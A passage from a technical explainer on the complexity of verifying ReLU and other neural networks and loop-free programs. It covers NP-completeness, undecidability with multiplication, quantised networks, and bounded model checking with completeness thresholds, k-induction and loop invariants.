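A satisfying assignment is a complete record of an accepting run, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate works. Each rule involves only the head's cell and its neighbours, which limits the growth of the formula's length to roughly T².

A Turing machine is essentially a loop that repeatedly applies its rule table. Cook and Levin's formula contains one copy of the loop body for each of the T steps, much as a bounded model checking formula contains one for each of k steps. The definition of NP guarantees that T steps are enough, but bounded model checking may miss a violation that takes more than the k steps the user picked.

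The theorem also gives a way to translate programs into networks. Given a loop-free program and an assertion, one can take a machine that checks the program's certificates, unroll it into a formula, convert the formula into clauses of three literals and build the gadgets. The resulting network can produce a forbidden output exactly when the program can violate its assertion, but it will be much larger than the program and have a very different structure.

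### What "the same problem" means

The translation turns every ReLU network into a loop-free program that computes the same function.

Some loop-free programs compute functions that no ReLU network can. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes the functions that ReLU networks compute as continuous and piecewise linear. They are continuous because weighted sums and ReLU are continuous, and so is any composition of them. A two-line program that outputs 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise has a jump at x = 0, so no ReLU network of any size computes the same function. A network can only approximate the jump with a steep slope.

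A verification query, however, only asks whether some suitable input exists, and a network can check a jump that it can't compute. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. Give the network a second input b for the result of the program and a third input t, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. Then require

```
b − ReLU(2b − 1) = 0
ReLU(x − b) = 0
ReLU(t − x − 2(1 − b)) = 0
```

The first line makes b either 0 or 1. If b is 0, the second line forces x ≤ 0 and the third holds automatically. If b is 1, the second line holds automatically and the third forces x ≥ t, so x is positive. The pairs of x and b that pass all three tests for some t are exactly the program's input-output pairs. The network can't compute b from x because it is continuous, so b is found as part of the search for an input.

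The two queries are equally hard in the sense that each translates into the other in polynomial time, with the same yes-or-no answer. This is a weak connection, because it holds between any two NP-complete problems, including many in timetabling and route planning. Networks and loop-free programs are more closely related, because every ReLU network is a loop-free program and the same kind of certificate works for both. Equal worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to running times in practice. In an experiment by Böing and colleagues, two solvers took vastly different times on the same formula.

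### Cases that are easier

The membership proof implies that networks with few ReLUs are easier to verify. A network with ten ReLUs has at most 1,024 activation patterns, so a verifier needs to solve at most 1,024 linear programs, regardless of the number of inputs and weights. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. The same is true of loop-free programs with a bounded number of branches.

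Verification can also be easier when the network has few inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) studies networks with one hidden layer. Each ReLU in that layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. These boundaries cut the input space into regions, and the network is affine within each one. With two inputs, 100 ReLUs create at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than their 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) conceivable activation patterns. With d inputs and m ReLUs, the number of regions is at most 2ᵐ and also at most of the order of mᵈ, which is polynomial in m when d is fixed. The second bound also appears in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024).

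Ferlez and Shoukry explain that this doesn't contradict the hardness proof, because the reduction from 3SAT uses a new input for every variable. Their bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it is of little use for an image with 784 pixels.

The method also works for a loop-free program in which no branch condition depends on the outcome of an earlier branch. The checker must then examine the boundaries separately, because the program's output can jump at a boundary and the assertion may fail only there. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of boundary pieces is also polynomial.

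Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take the maximum of several minimums of affine functions. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but the rewritten network may be exponentially larger, and checking is fast only relative to its size.

With more hidden layers, the regions multiply. Inside each region of the first layer, the second layer draws its own boundaries, and so on. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that goes through all the regions. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

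n^(h·d)

for h hidden layers of at most n neurons and d inputs. This is polynomial if both h and d are fixed. The exponent can still be very large for networks of modest size. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, which makes the bound 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can keep the number of inputs, d, out of the exponent of its running time, even for networks with one hidden layer. Even a small d therefore increases the running time by more than a constant factor. If 3SAT has no algorithm that is substantially faster than exponential, the exponent must grow in proportion to d, and going through the regions is essentially optimal in the worst case.

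If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. Froese and colleagues pack a whole list of choices into the digits of one number. In base ten, for example, the input 302 would stand for the choices 3, 0 and 2. To find the first digit, the network counts how many of the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900 the input has reached. It tests the first threshold with

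ReLU(2(x − 100) + 1) − ReLU(2(x − 100)),

which rises from 0 at x = 99.5 to 1 at x = 100 and then stays there. This is a slope and not a jump, but whole numbers never fall on the slope. The network then subtracts the hundreds, and the following layers extract the remaining digits in the same way, so a longer list of choices requires a deeper network. A loop-free program can unpack its input with ordinary comparisons such as `x >= 100`, and so a single input doesn't make programs easy to check either.

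## Is the absence of loops enough to make verification decidable?

The proof that checking loop-free programs is in NP depends on linear arithmetic as well as the absence of loops, because it reduces each execution path to a linear program. If programs can also multiply variables together, the problem can become undecidable, even for programs without branches.

### A loop-free program that reads unbounded integers

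Suppose the three inputs of this program are integers of any size:

```
p = x*x*x + y*y*y + z*z*z - 42;
assert(p != 0);
```

The program has only one execution path. The assertion fails if 42 is the sum of the cubes of three integers, which may be negative. Mathematicians searched for such a sum for decades before Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one in 2019, with three 17-digit integers.

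Any other polynomial with integer coefficients could replace this one, because computing it takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications. A method that could verify all such programs could therefore tell whether any given polynomial equals 0 for some choice of integers. David Hilbert asked for such a method in 1900, as the tenth in a list of problems. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that none exists. Checking loop-free programs with unbounded integers and multiplication is therefore undecidable.

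A computer can still try all combinations of integers in turn. It will eventually find a violation if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends. There is no general formula for when it is safe to stop, since such a formula would turn the search into a decision method.

The theorem also shows how a program without loops can be as hard to check as one with loops. For any program and input, one can construct a polynomial that has an integer zero exactly when the program halts. That zero encodes a complete record of the run. The polynomial has a fixed number of unknowns, but each can have any number of digits, so the record can be of any length. Cook and Levin's formula has separate variables for every step, so its size limits the length of the run.

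Without multiplication of variables, integers don't make verification undecidable. Bollig notes that Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition and comparison, is decidable but becomes undecidable when multiplication is added, a result that goes back to Gödel. That result concerns statements that can mix "for all" with "there exists". Verification queries use only "there exists", so proving them undecidable with multiplication requires Matiyasevich's stronger theorem.

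Networks can have the same problem. A ReLU network can't multiply two of its inputs, but a network whose activation function is f(x) = x² can, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2.

Such a network can compute any polynomial. If its inputs can be integers of any size, verifying it is undecidable, even though it is feedforward and has a fixed number of layers.

### Real numbers with multiplication

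If the inputs are real numbers, the question about 42 becomes trivial, because one can set y and z to 0 and x to the cube root of 42, about 3.476. Equations that are very hard to solve in integers are often easy in real numbers. Alfred Tarski showed in 1951 that an algorithm can handle all of them, along with every other statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there exists", as Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recount in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*.

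Tarski's method, quantifier elimination, replaces a statement about an unknown number with an equivalent one that no longer mentions it. For example, there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0. Once the algorithm has removed every unknown, only comparisons between known numbers are left. Verification is therefore decidable for loop-free programs that add and multiply exact real numbers, including networks with squaring activations.

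Real arithmetic with multiplication takes more computation to decide than linear arithmetic. According to Bollig, the running time of Tarski's algorithm grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, while later algorithms take doubly exponential time. Verification queries are easier than general statements because they use only "there exists". In 1988 John Canny gave an algorithm that decides them using memory polynomial in the size of the query. This puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger.

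It is unclear whether these queries are also in NP, because the numbers a program computes can become too long to serve as certificates. Doubling a number adds only one binary digit, but a program that starts with 2 and squares it a thousand times produces a number with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ binary digits.

### Sigmoid, tanh and the exponential function

Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Two common ones are

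σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1) and tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid rises gradually from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Both contain the exponential function, which Tarski's theorem doesn't cover. Tarski asked whether the theorem could be extended to it, a question now known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect it to network verification. One can replace every equation y = σ(x) in a verification query with

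(eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ

and treat tanh similarly. The result is a statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. If such statements are decidable, so is verification for networks with sigmoid and tanh.

To prove the converse, Isac and colleagues need a less common activation function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. With its help, a query can express ln x for every positive x. If x is at least 1, ln x is simply NLReLU(x − 1). If x lies between 0 and 1,

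ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

The inverse functions are available because a query can include a search for a number a with σ(a) = x. At x = 1/2, for instance, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, the logarithm of 1/2.

Logarithms then provide multiplication, since ln a + ln b = ln(ab) for positive a and b, and inverting the logarithm gives the exponential function. With a theorem by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie, these operations are enough to translate Tarski's question into verification queries. Verification is therefore decidable for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU exactly when the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

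Isac and colleagues say in their conclusion that the converse currently depends on NLReLU, although the paper's abstract highlights sigmoid and tanh. Verification of networks without NLReLU could therefore be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that an algorithm for deciding whether an equation made of polynomials and exponentials has a real solution would settle Tarski's question. A loop-free program that can multiply and call an exact `exp` can test any such equation in a single assertion, so verifying these programs is equivalent to Tarski's problem, even without NLReLU.

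The problem appears to still be open. In 1996 Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture in number theory is, roughly, that numbers and their exponentials have no algebraic relations except those that follow from known rules such as eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣeʸ. It would help with testing whether an expression is exactly 0. Computing enough digits will show that a non-zero expression isn't 0, but no number of digits can prove that an expression is 0. If the conjecture is true, every expression that equals 0 has an algebraic explanation, which an algorithm can search for while it computes digits.

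Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof of decidability, but it also assumes Schanuel's conjecture. They recall that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes decidability with the real exponential function as a conjecture. D'Aquino and Eterović also treat Schanuel's conjecture as unproved in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026).

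Two easier cases are settled. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. They also cite a result for deeper networks that allows a small error, for example by asking whether the output can reach −ε, for a chosen ε > 0, instead of 0. This version is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks, so the open question matters only to those who need exact answers.

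With the sine function, by contrast, exact verification is undecidable. Consider a program whose inputs are exact real numbers and that begins with

```
assume(3 < p && p < 4);
assume(sin(p) == 0);
assume(sin(p*x) == 0);
```

The first two lines force p to be π, and the third then forces x to be an integer. With a line like the third for every other input, the program can test for integer zeros of polynomials, so verifying such programs again means solving Hilbert's tenth problem. The real exponential function can't pick out the integers in this way. Berarducci and Gallinaro explain that any set of real numbers definable with it, together with addition, multiplication and comparison, consists of finitely many intervals and points, which is not true of the integers.

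### Machine numbers

Computers store most numbers in a fixed number of bits, so each input has finitely many possible values. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. A loop-free program finishes on each of them, so a verifier could in principle run the program on every combination. Verification is therefore decidable, whatever operations the program uses.

This doesn't solve Hilbert's problem, because machine arithmetic can give a different answer than ordinary integers do. Unsigned 32-bit integers wrap around to 0 when they reach 2³², and in this arithmetic every odd number is a cube. The assertion about 42 therefore fails for y = 1, z = 0 and some x whose cube wraps around to 41. No ordinary integer x works with these values of y and z, since 41 isn't a cube.

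For a fixed width such as 32 bits, checking loop-free programs is NP-complete, even with multiplication. The certificate is the violating input, which has 32 bits per variable. NP-hardness follows from SAT, because a program can evaluate a Boolean formula.

A network that runs on such numbers is called quantised, especially if the numbers are very short. Quantised networks need fewer resources to run, but the rounding can invalidate a proof that assumed exact real numbers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes networks in which each neuron computes its weighted sum in fixed-point arithmetic, where the number of digits after the point is fixed. The neuron then rounds the sum and replaces values outside the permitted range with the nearest end of the range.

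Verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. This would make them harder to verify than real-valued ReLU networks, unless NP and PSPACE are equal. But the theorem depends on how one writes down the specification and the number of bits.

### Where the extra difficulty comes from

Henzinger and colleagues use bit-vector specifications, which treat each number as a string of bits. These specifications can compare strings for equality and apply "and", "or" and "not" to every position at once. For example, a specification can require that two outputs never have a 1 in the same position, which a list of linear inequalities can't express directly.

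The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, in which "for every" and "there exists" can alternate. Deciding whether they are true is PSPACE-complete. A simple example is the statement that for every a and every b there is a c that equals "a and b". The variables a and b have four combinations of values, so the network works with numbers of four bits, one for each combination:

```
a = 0011
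b = 0101
c = 0001
```

The network's output strings for a and b are fixed, and its input determines the string for c. The specification evaluates the formula in all four columns and requires the result to be 1111. An input that achieves this exists exactly when the statement is true. In formulas where c comes before b, the construction must also ensure that the choice of c does not depend on b.

With k variables under "for every", the strings need 2ᵏ bits, which is 1,048,576 bits for k = 20. The query contains only the number 2ᵏ, not the strings, and that number has k + 1 binary digits. A short query can therefore describe a network that computes with extremely long numbers. The violating input is then too long to serve as a certificate, so the usual proof of membership in NP fails.

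Alsmann and colleagues treat separately the cases where the network is already quantised and its weights have the same format as the numbers it computes with. The query must then contain at least one full-length number, so an input can't be exponentially longer than the query and can serve as the certificate. This puts verification in NP for both linear and bit-vector specifications, since a bit-vector formula can also be checked quickly on given strings. The hardness proof from 3SAT still works because its gadgets need only the constants 0, 1 and 1/2 and enough bits to count the clauses, so verification is NP-complete for both kinds of specification.

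In the other group, the network has exact fractions as weights, and the number of bits is a separate input written in binary. This corresponds to a trained network that is to be run at a specified precision. Alsmann and colleagues state that verification remains NP-complete here if the specification is linear. Their proof assumes that rounding the network to the given precision takes polynomial time, which isn't obvious when the rounded numbers can be exponentially long. With bit-vector specifications, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic.

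The proof that polynomial memory is enough uses an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs one bit position at a time, starting with the least significant. This resembles adding two long numbers by hand, which requires remembering only the current position and the carry. The automaton stores a position counter, a carry for each neuron, rounding information and a guessed activation pattern. The size of the carries depends on the weights and the number of connections, but not on the length of the numbers. Bollig uses a related method to show that linear real arithmetic is decidable even when statements mix "for all" and "there exists". Those automata read the infinite binary expansions of real numbers in parallel and check their sums digit by digit.

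Floating-point numbers make this harder. They consist of a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Before adding two of them, a computer has to line up their digits, which can mean shifting one number by the difference between the exponents. If the exponents can be very large, the automaton would have to store exponentially many bits. Alsmann and colleagues avoid this by fixing the number of exponent bits and letting only the number of digits vary, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete again. They consider this realistic because common hardware formats often differ in precision but not in range.

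For general floating-point arithmetic, the problem is known to be PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. Its exact complexity is still open.

The two groups disagree about what causes the jump from NP to PSPACE. Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the quantised networks, because checking whether a bit-vector formula alone has a solution is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language, because verifying quantised networks against linear specifications stays in NP. Their results suggest that neither causes the jump alone. A bit-vector formula treats each bit position separately, so it can't force exponentially many positions to follow a complicated pattern without the network's arithmetic, which connects them through carries and shifts.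 Even with both, the problem is NP-complete unless the number of bits is a separate input written in binary.

This makes the PSPACE result less relevant in practice than it may seem. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that the result helps explain why verifiers for quantised networks lag behind those for real-valued ones. But their own experiments used a 6-bit network and ordinary robustness properties, for which the problem is in NP. They also improved the translation into a solver's input, which raised the share of solved queries from 1% to about 56% for the largest perturbations of handwritten digits that they tested.

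### Results by type of arithmetic

The table lists the complexity of the verification query for each kind of arithmetic. The entries for programs with a variable number of bits cover only those translated from networks, since other programs may use operations that networks lack.

| Arithmetic | Network | Loop-free program | Verification query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reals, linear | ReLU | addition, comparison, multiplication by constants | decidable, NP-complete |
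| Unbounded integers, linear | ReLU with integer inputs | the same operations on integers | decidable, NP-complete |
| Unbounded integers with multiplication | squaring activation, integer inputs | products of integer variables | undecidable |
| Reals with multiplication | squaring activation | products of real variables | decidable, NP-hard and in PSPACE |
| Reals with the exponential function | sigmoid, tanh, NLReLU | products and exact `exp` | open, decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
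| Reals with multiplication and sine | squaring and sine activations | products and exact `sin` | undecidable |
| Machine numbers of fixed width | already quantised, linear or bit-vector specification | for example, 32-bit integers | decidable, NP-complete |
| Number of bits given separately in binary, linear specification | quantised after training | the same network as code | decidable, NP-complete according to Alsmann and colleagues |
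| Number of bits given separately in binary, bit-vector specification, fixed point or constant exponent width | quantised after training | the same network as code | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits given separately in binary, bit-vector specification, general floating point | quantised after training | the same network as code | decidable, PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |

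## What is lost when a program's loops are bounded?

Verifying loop-free programs in linear arithmetic is decidable even if their integers can be of any size. But Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that a program with loops can carry out any computation with only two unbounded integer variables, even if it can only add 1, subtract 1 and test for 0. Verifying such programs is therefore undecidable, as it is for programs in general. Bounded model checking avoids this by cutting off every loop after k passes, but its answer covers only runs in which no loop takes more than k passes.

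### The halting argument

Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` could always tell correctly whether program p stops when it runs on input x. Then one could write

```
void g(program p) {
    if (halts(p, p))
        while (1) { }
}
```

The program g takes the source code of a program p and calls `halts` to find out whether p stops when given its own source code. If `halts` returns true, g enters an endless loop, and if it returns false, g stops. When g runs on its own source code, it therefore runs forever if `halts(g, g)` returns true and stops if it returns false. Both answers are wrong, so no such function exists. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

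A verifier that worked for all programs could decide whether any program stops. We would delete the program's assertions and put `assert(0)` at every point where it can stop. In C, 0 means false, so the assertion fails exactly when a run reaches it, and the verifier would report that failure.

The contradiction arises only if programs can use unlimited time and memory. An algorithm can decide whether p stops within a million steps by running p for that long. If g calls this algorithm, g takes more than a million steps, so "no" is the right answer for g, even though g stops later. A limit on memory has a similar effect. A halting checker exists for all programs that use at most a gigabyte, but it needs more than a gigabyte itself, so a g that calls it isn't one of the programs it has to check.

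Checking loop-free programs that multiply unbounded integers is undecidable too, but even a single line of such a program can need an unlimited amount of time and memory. The inputs can have any number of digits, and a processor needs more elementary steps to multiply longer numbers.

### Finite memory

A program with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible memory contents at each line of its code. Each combination of line and memory contents is a state. If the program reads no input while running and takes more steps than it has states, some state must occur twice, and the program then repeats itself forever. If it does read input while running, its states and the possible steps between them form a finite graph, and a computer can search it for a path to a failing assertion. Verification is therefore decidable, although the graph can be enormous. With a million bits, the number of possible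 memory contents has about 300,000 digits.

The search takes far less memory than storing the graph would. It can guess a run one step at a time and store only the current state and a step count, which takes about 2n bits plus the position in the code. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can do the same search in polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because a loop over n bits can simulate any machine that uses polynomial memory.

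Godefroid and Yannakakis, in *Analysis of Boolean Programs*, worked out how the complexity depends on the program's structure when all variables are true or false. The question is whether a run can reach a given line, such as one that reports an error:

| Boolean program | Complexity |
|---|---|
| with recursion | EXPTIME-complete |
| with loops but no recursion | PSPACE-complete |
| without loops or recursion, function calls nested to any depth | PSPACE-complete |
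| without loops or recursion, function calls nested to a fixed depth | NP-complete |

EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Recursion gives a program unlimited memory, because every unfinished call stores its variables on a stack. The first row is still decidable because the program can use only the top of the stack, which makes this memory much less powerful than Minsky's two integers. Unlimited time and memory are therefore necessary for undecidability but not always enough.

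### A bug at the eleventh pass

Consider this program, in which `more()` stands for an input that can be true or false each time:

```
x = 0;
while (more()) {
    x = x + 1;
    assert(x <= 10);
}
```

Unrolled as in Diffblue's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, a page of the CBMC manual, the program begins

```
x = 0;
if (more()) {
    x = x + 1;
    assert(x <= 10);
    if (more()) {
        x = x + 1;
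        assert(x <= 10);
        ...
```

With ten copies of the body, x is at most 10, so the solver finds no violation. The eleventh copy adds the equation x₁₁ = x₁₀ + 1. Now if `more()` is true eleven times, x reaches 11 and the assertion fails.

The result for ten passes is still useful because it covers every possible input, which testing rarely does. If a loop read a new 32-bit number on each pass, ten passes would cover 2³²⁰ input sequences. But the result doesn't show whether an eleventh pass could cause a violation. *2LS for Program Analysis*, a 2023 description of another verifier, says that an unrolling limit under-approximates the reachable states. Every violation in the formula is therefore real, but the formula leaves out violations that need more passes.

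Raising the bound k will eventually uncover any bug. If there is none, the procedure never ends, as Biere and colleagues point out. They ran into this with a circuit that shares one resource among several users. They wanted to prove that every request eventually succeeds, but they had no upper limit on the length of a counterexample, so they could report only that there was none of length 5 or 10.

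Some bugs appear after very few passes. In an example by Kroening and colleagues, a loop acquires and releases a lock, and CBMC finds a bug with two passes but not with one. If the first pass doesn't take the lock, the program still subtracts 1 from a counter that is already 0. The counter is unsigned, so it wraps around to its largest value, and the second pass releases a lock that the program doesn't hold. Other bugs take many more passes. In *Detecting deep bugs with CBMC*, Martin (2021) asks about an assertion that fails only when a counter reaches 1,000, which takes at least a thousand passes.

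If a loop runs 10,000 times and the limit is 20, no run of the unrolled program gets past the loop, so the check never tests an assertion that comes after it. CBMC has an option that lets runs leave the loop early, but according to the manual, CBMC can then report violations that the original program doesn't have.

### Unwinding assertions

The simplest way to turn a bounded check into a full proof is to show that the loop never runs longer than the limit. An unwinding assertion does this by requiring the loop's condition to be false after the last copy of the body, and the solver checks it like any other assertion. For the counter above, it fails at every limit because `more()` can always return true again. If the condition were `x < 8 && more()`, the loop could run at most eight times. Eight copies would then satisfy the unwinding assertion, and the check would prove `x <= 10` for all runs.

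The limit doesn't have to be visible in the code. Kroening and colleagues give the example of a binary search through 16 numbers, where CBMC can't find the limit by itself. Each pass at least halves the part of the array still to search, from 16 numbers to 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0, so there are at most five passes. The user has to set the limit to 6, because the program tests the loop condition once more before leaving the loop. For the same reason, a loop that runs 100 times needs a limit of 101.

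A loop with a constant bound, like those in the inference code of a feedforward network, needs nothing beyond full unrolling.

Unwinding assertions fail if the loop has no bound, and they become impractical if the bound is large. *Proving Safety with Trace Automata and Bounded Model Checking* (2014) gives an example of a loop with 10⁶ passes, where the assertion fails for every lower limit. If the number of passes is an arbitrary 32-bit input, the necessary limit rises to 2³². The paper describes acceleration, which adds a shortcut that performs many passes at once. With this shortcut, a solver could find the bug in the counter in one pass, by adding 11 to x. The shortcut doesn't make the unwinding assertion easier to satisfy, because the program can still run the loop one pass at a time.

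### Completeness thresholds

Some loops run forever but reach only a few different states:

```
x = 0;
while (1) {
    assert(x != 10);
    if (x == 5) x = 0;
    else x = x + 1;
}
```

The unwinding assertion fails at every limit, because the loop never ends. But x only takes the values 0 to 5, and six passes check the program's own assertion on all of them. Later passes repeat earlier ones, so the bounded check is a full proof.

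Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, call such a limit a completeness threshold. It is any number such that if there is no counterexample up to that length, there is none at all. Every system with finitely many states has one. Finding the smallest is at least as hard as checking the property, since it is 0 if the property holds and the length of the shortest counterexample if it doesn't. In practice, people therefore look for a larger threshold that is easier to compute.

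For assertions, one such number is the diameter, which here means the number of steps in the shortest route from the starting state to the most distant state. In the example it is five, the distance from 0 to 5. To confirm that a number is the diameter, a checker must show that for every longer path there exists a shorter one to the same state. A SAT solver can't handle this mixture of "for every" and "there exists" directly.

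Biere and colleagues therefore also propose the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice. A SAT solver can look for a path of length k whose states are all different, and if there is none, the recurrence diameter is below k. They used this test to complete the proof for another circuit, a barrel shifter, whose recurrence diameter equals its number of registers. But the recurrence diameter can be much larger than the diameter. If every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, but a path without repetition can pass through all the states.

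The test also needs a large formula, because comparing every pair of states on a path of k steps takes about k² comparisons. Kroening and Strichman (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Recurrence Diameters*, reduced this by having the formula sort the states first. Sorting puts equal states next to each other, so only neighbours need comparing, and the formula grows roughly as k(log k)². Clarke and colleagues measured sorting to be faster for paths of more than about 60 steps.

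Counters make thresholds very large. Suppose the loop above also contains `n = n + 1`, where n is an unsigned 32-bit number. The state now consists of x and n, and repeats only after 3 · 2³² (about 12.9 billion) passes. A tool could delete n here because it has no effect on the assertion, but it couldn't do so if the assertion depended on n. According to Clarke and colleagues, counters are the main cause of exponentially long paths in hardware, and designs without them are much easier to check. They also cite a study in which about a quarter of the circuit components had a diameter below 20.

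In general, n bits of memory can require a threshold on the order of 2ⁿ. The formula then has exponentially many variables, and solving it can take time exponential in the number of variables. The method is therefore doubly exponential in the worst case, while other model checking methods are only singly exponential because they store visited states. A polynomial threshold for all finite-memory programs would put their verification in NP, which would imply that NP equals PSPACE.

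When memory is unbounded, no algorithm can compute a threshold for every program, because checking programs up to their thresholds would then decide verification, which is undecidable. Thresholds can still help with individual variables. In an example from *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023), a program has two sizes, s and n. A proof with s fixed at 2 is as strong as a proof for every s, but it covers only the values of n that the tool has checked.

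### k-induction

A proof by induction can avoid going through all the reachable states. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) described a method for circuits that is now known as k-induction. The base case is an ordinary bounded check of the first k passes. The inductive step starts from any state, including states the program can never reach, and checks whether the assertion can hold for k passes in a row and fail on the next. If neither part finds a violation, the assertion always holds.

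In the loop with `x != 10`, the step fails with k = 1 because x = 9 satisfies the assertion and x is 10 on the next pass. The program never reaches 9, but the step doesn't exclude unreachable states. With k = 4, the solver can still find the sequence 6, 7, 8, 9, followed by 10. With k = 5, it would need a value that leads to 6. None exists, because the program sets x back to 0 after 5, so the step succeeds. It also succeeds at k = 5 if the loop contains the 32-bit counter n, for which the diameter is about 12.9 billion.

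Sheeran and colleagues found a similar advantage in real circuits. They proved in about one second that two versions of a 64-bit counter behave identically, even though the counter has 2⁶⁴ states. Ordinary induction was enough because if the two versions agree now, they also agree after the next step. Other designs needed induction over longer sequences of steps. For an 11-bit counter with one, two and three extra pipeline stages, the induction depth rose from 2 to 6 to 10, and the running time from 46 to 283 to 526 seconds.

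The method can also fail for every k. If an input can make the program leave x unchanged on some passes, the solver can choose a sequence of any number of 9s followed by 10. Sheeran and colleagues exclude such sequences by requiring all the states on a path to be different. This misses no bugs, because any reachable violation can also be reached without repeating a state. With this restriction, k-induction eventually succeeds for every correct system with finitely many states, but k may have to be as large as the length of the longest path without a repeated state.

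The counter n is again a problem because it changes on every pass. The states (9, n), (9, n + 1) and so on are all different, so the restriction excludes nothing for billions of passes. If n is an unbounded integer, it never excludes anything. Clarke and colleagues note that in the worst case k-induction has to go as far as the completeness threshold, and that a plain bounded check to that point would be easier.

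### Loop invariants

In the last example, the solver lacks the fact that x never exceeds 5. A fact of this type is called a loop invariant. It must be true when the program enters the loop, every pass must preserve it, and it must imply the assertion. The statement x ≤ 5 meets all three conditions. It is true at the start, where x is 0. If x is at most 5 before a pass, its next value is 0, x + 1 (only when x is at most 4), or x itself, and none of these exceeds 5. The invariant implies the assertion because a number that is at most 5 can't be 10. The proof works for any n, however often x stays the same.

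Each condition concerns at most one pass through the loop, so the solver only has to check loop-free code, even if the loop runs forever. The hard part is finding the invariant. The assertion itself is often not enough. For example, `x != 10` may be true on every pass, but an arbitrary state can satisfy it and still lead to 10. TU Graz's *SAT-Based Model Checking* (2024) lists searching for an inductive invariant stronger than the property as one of the available techniques.

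Tools can find many invariants automatically. In *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants*, Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015) infer linear inequalities such as x ≤ 5 and add them to k-induction. For each k, their algorithm looks for a bug, checks whether it has fully unrolled every loop, and then tries the inductive step.

No tool can find a suitable invariant for every correct program. Some correct programs that use loops and linear arithmetic on unbounded integers have no suitable invariant that can be written in linear arithmetic. If they all had one, an algorithm could try every possible invariant in turn while a bounded model checker searched for bugs at increasing depths. One of the two searches would always succeed, so verification would be decidable, but it is undecidable for these programs.

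### Short programs with long runs

Even if a loop's bound is known, unrolling can make the program exponentially longer. If x is an unsigned n-bit number, the loop in

```
x = 0;
do x = x + 1; while (x != 0);
```

runs 2ⁿ times before x wraps around to 0. For n = 64, at ten bytes per copy of the body, the unrolled program would take up about 180 billion gigabytes. Moving from 32 to 64 bits changes only the type of x in the source code but makes the unrolled program about four billion times longer.

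Checking loop-free programs is in NP relative to the length of the unrolled program, but it can be much harder relative to the length of the source code. According to Godefroid and Yannakakis, short descriptions of long objects often turn NP-complete problems into NEXPTIME-complete ones. For Boolean programs with loops, the increase is smaller, to PSPACE, because only n bits carry over from each pass to the next and a checker can discard the earlier passes. Unless NP equals PSPACE, no efficient method can translate all these programs into Boolean formulas for a SAT solver, so the exponential growth isn't just a weakness of unrolling.

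Function calls can have the same effect without any loop. If each of 30 functions calls the next one twice, the function at the end of the chain runs about a billion times. This explains the difference between the last two rows of the table for Boolean programs. A loop-free program with function calls is therefore only as easy to check as the NP result implies if the calls nest to a fixed depth or the code already contains a separate copy for each call.

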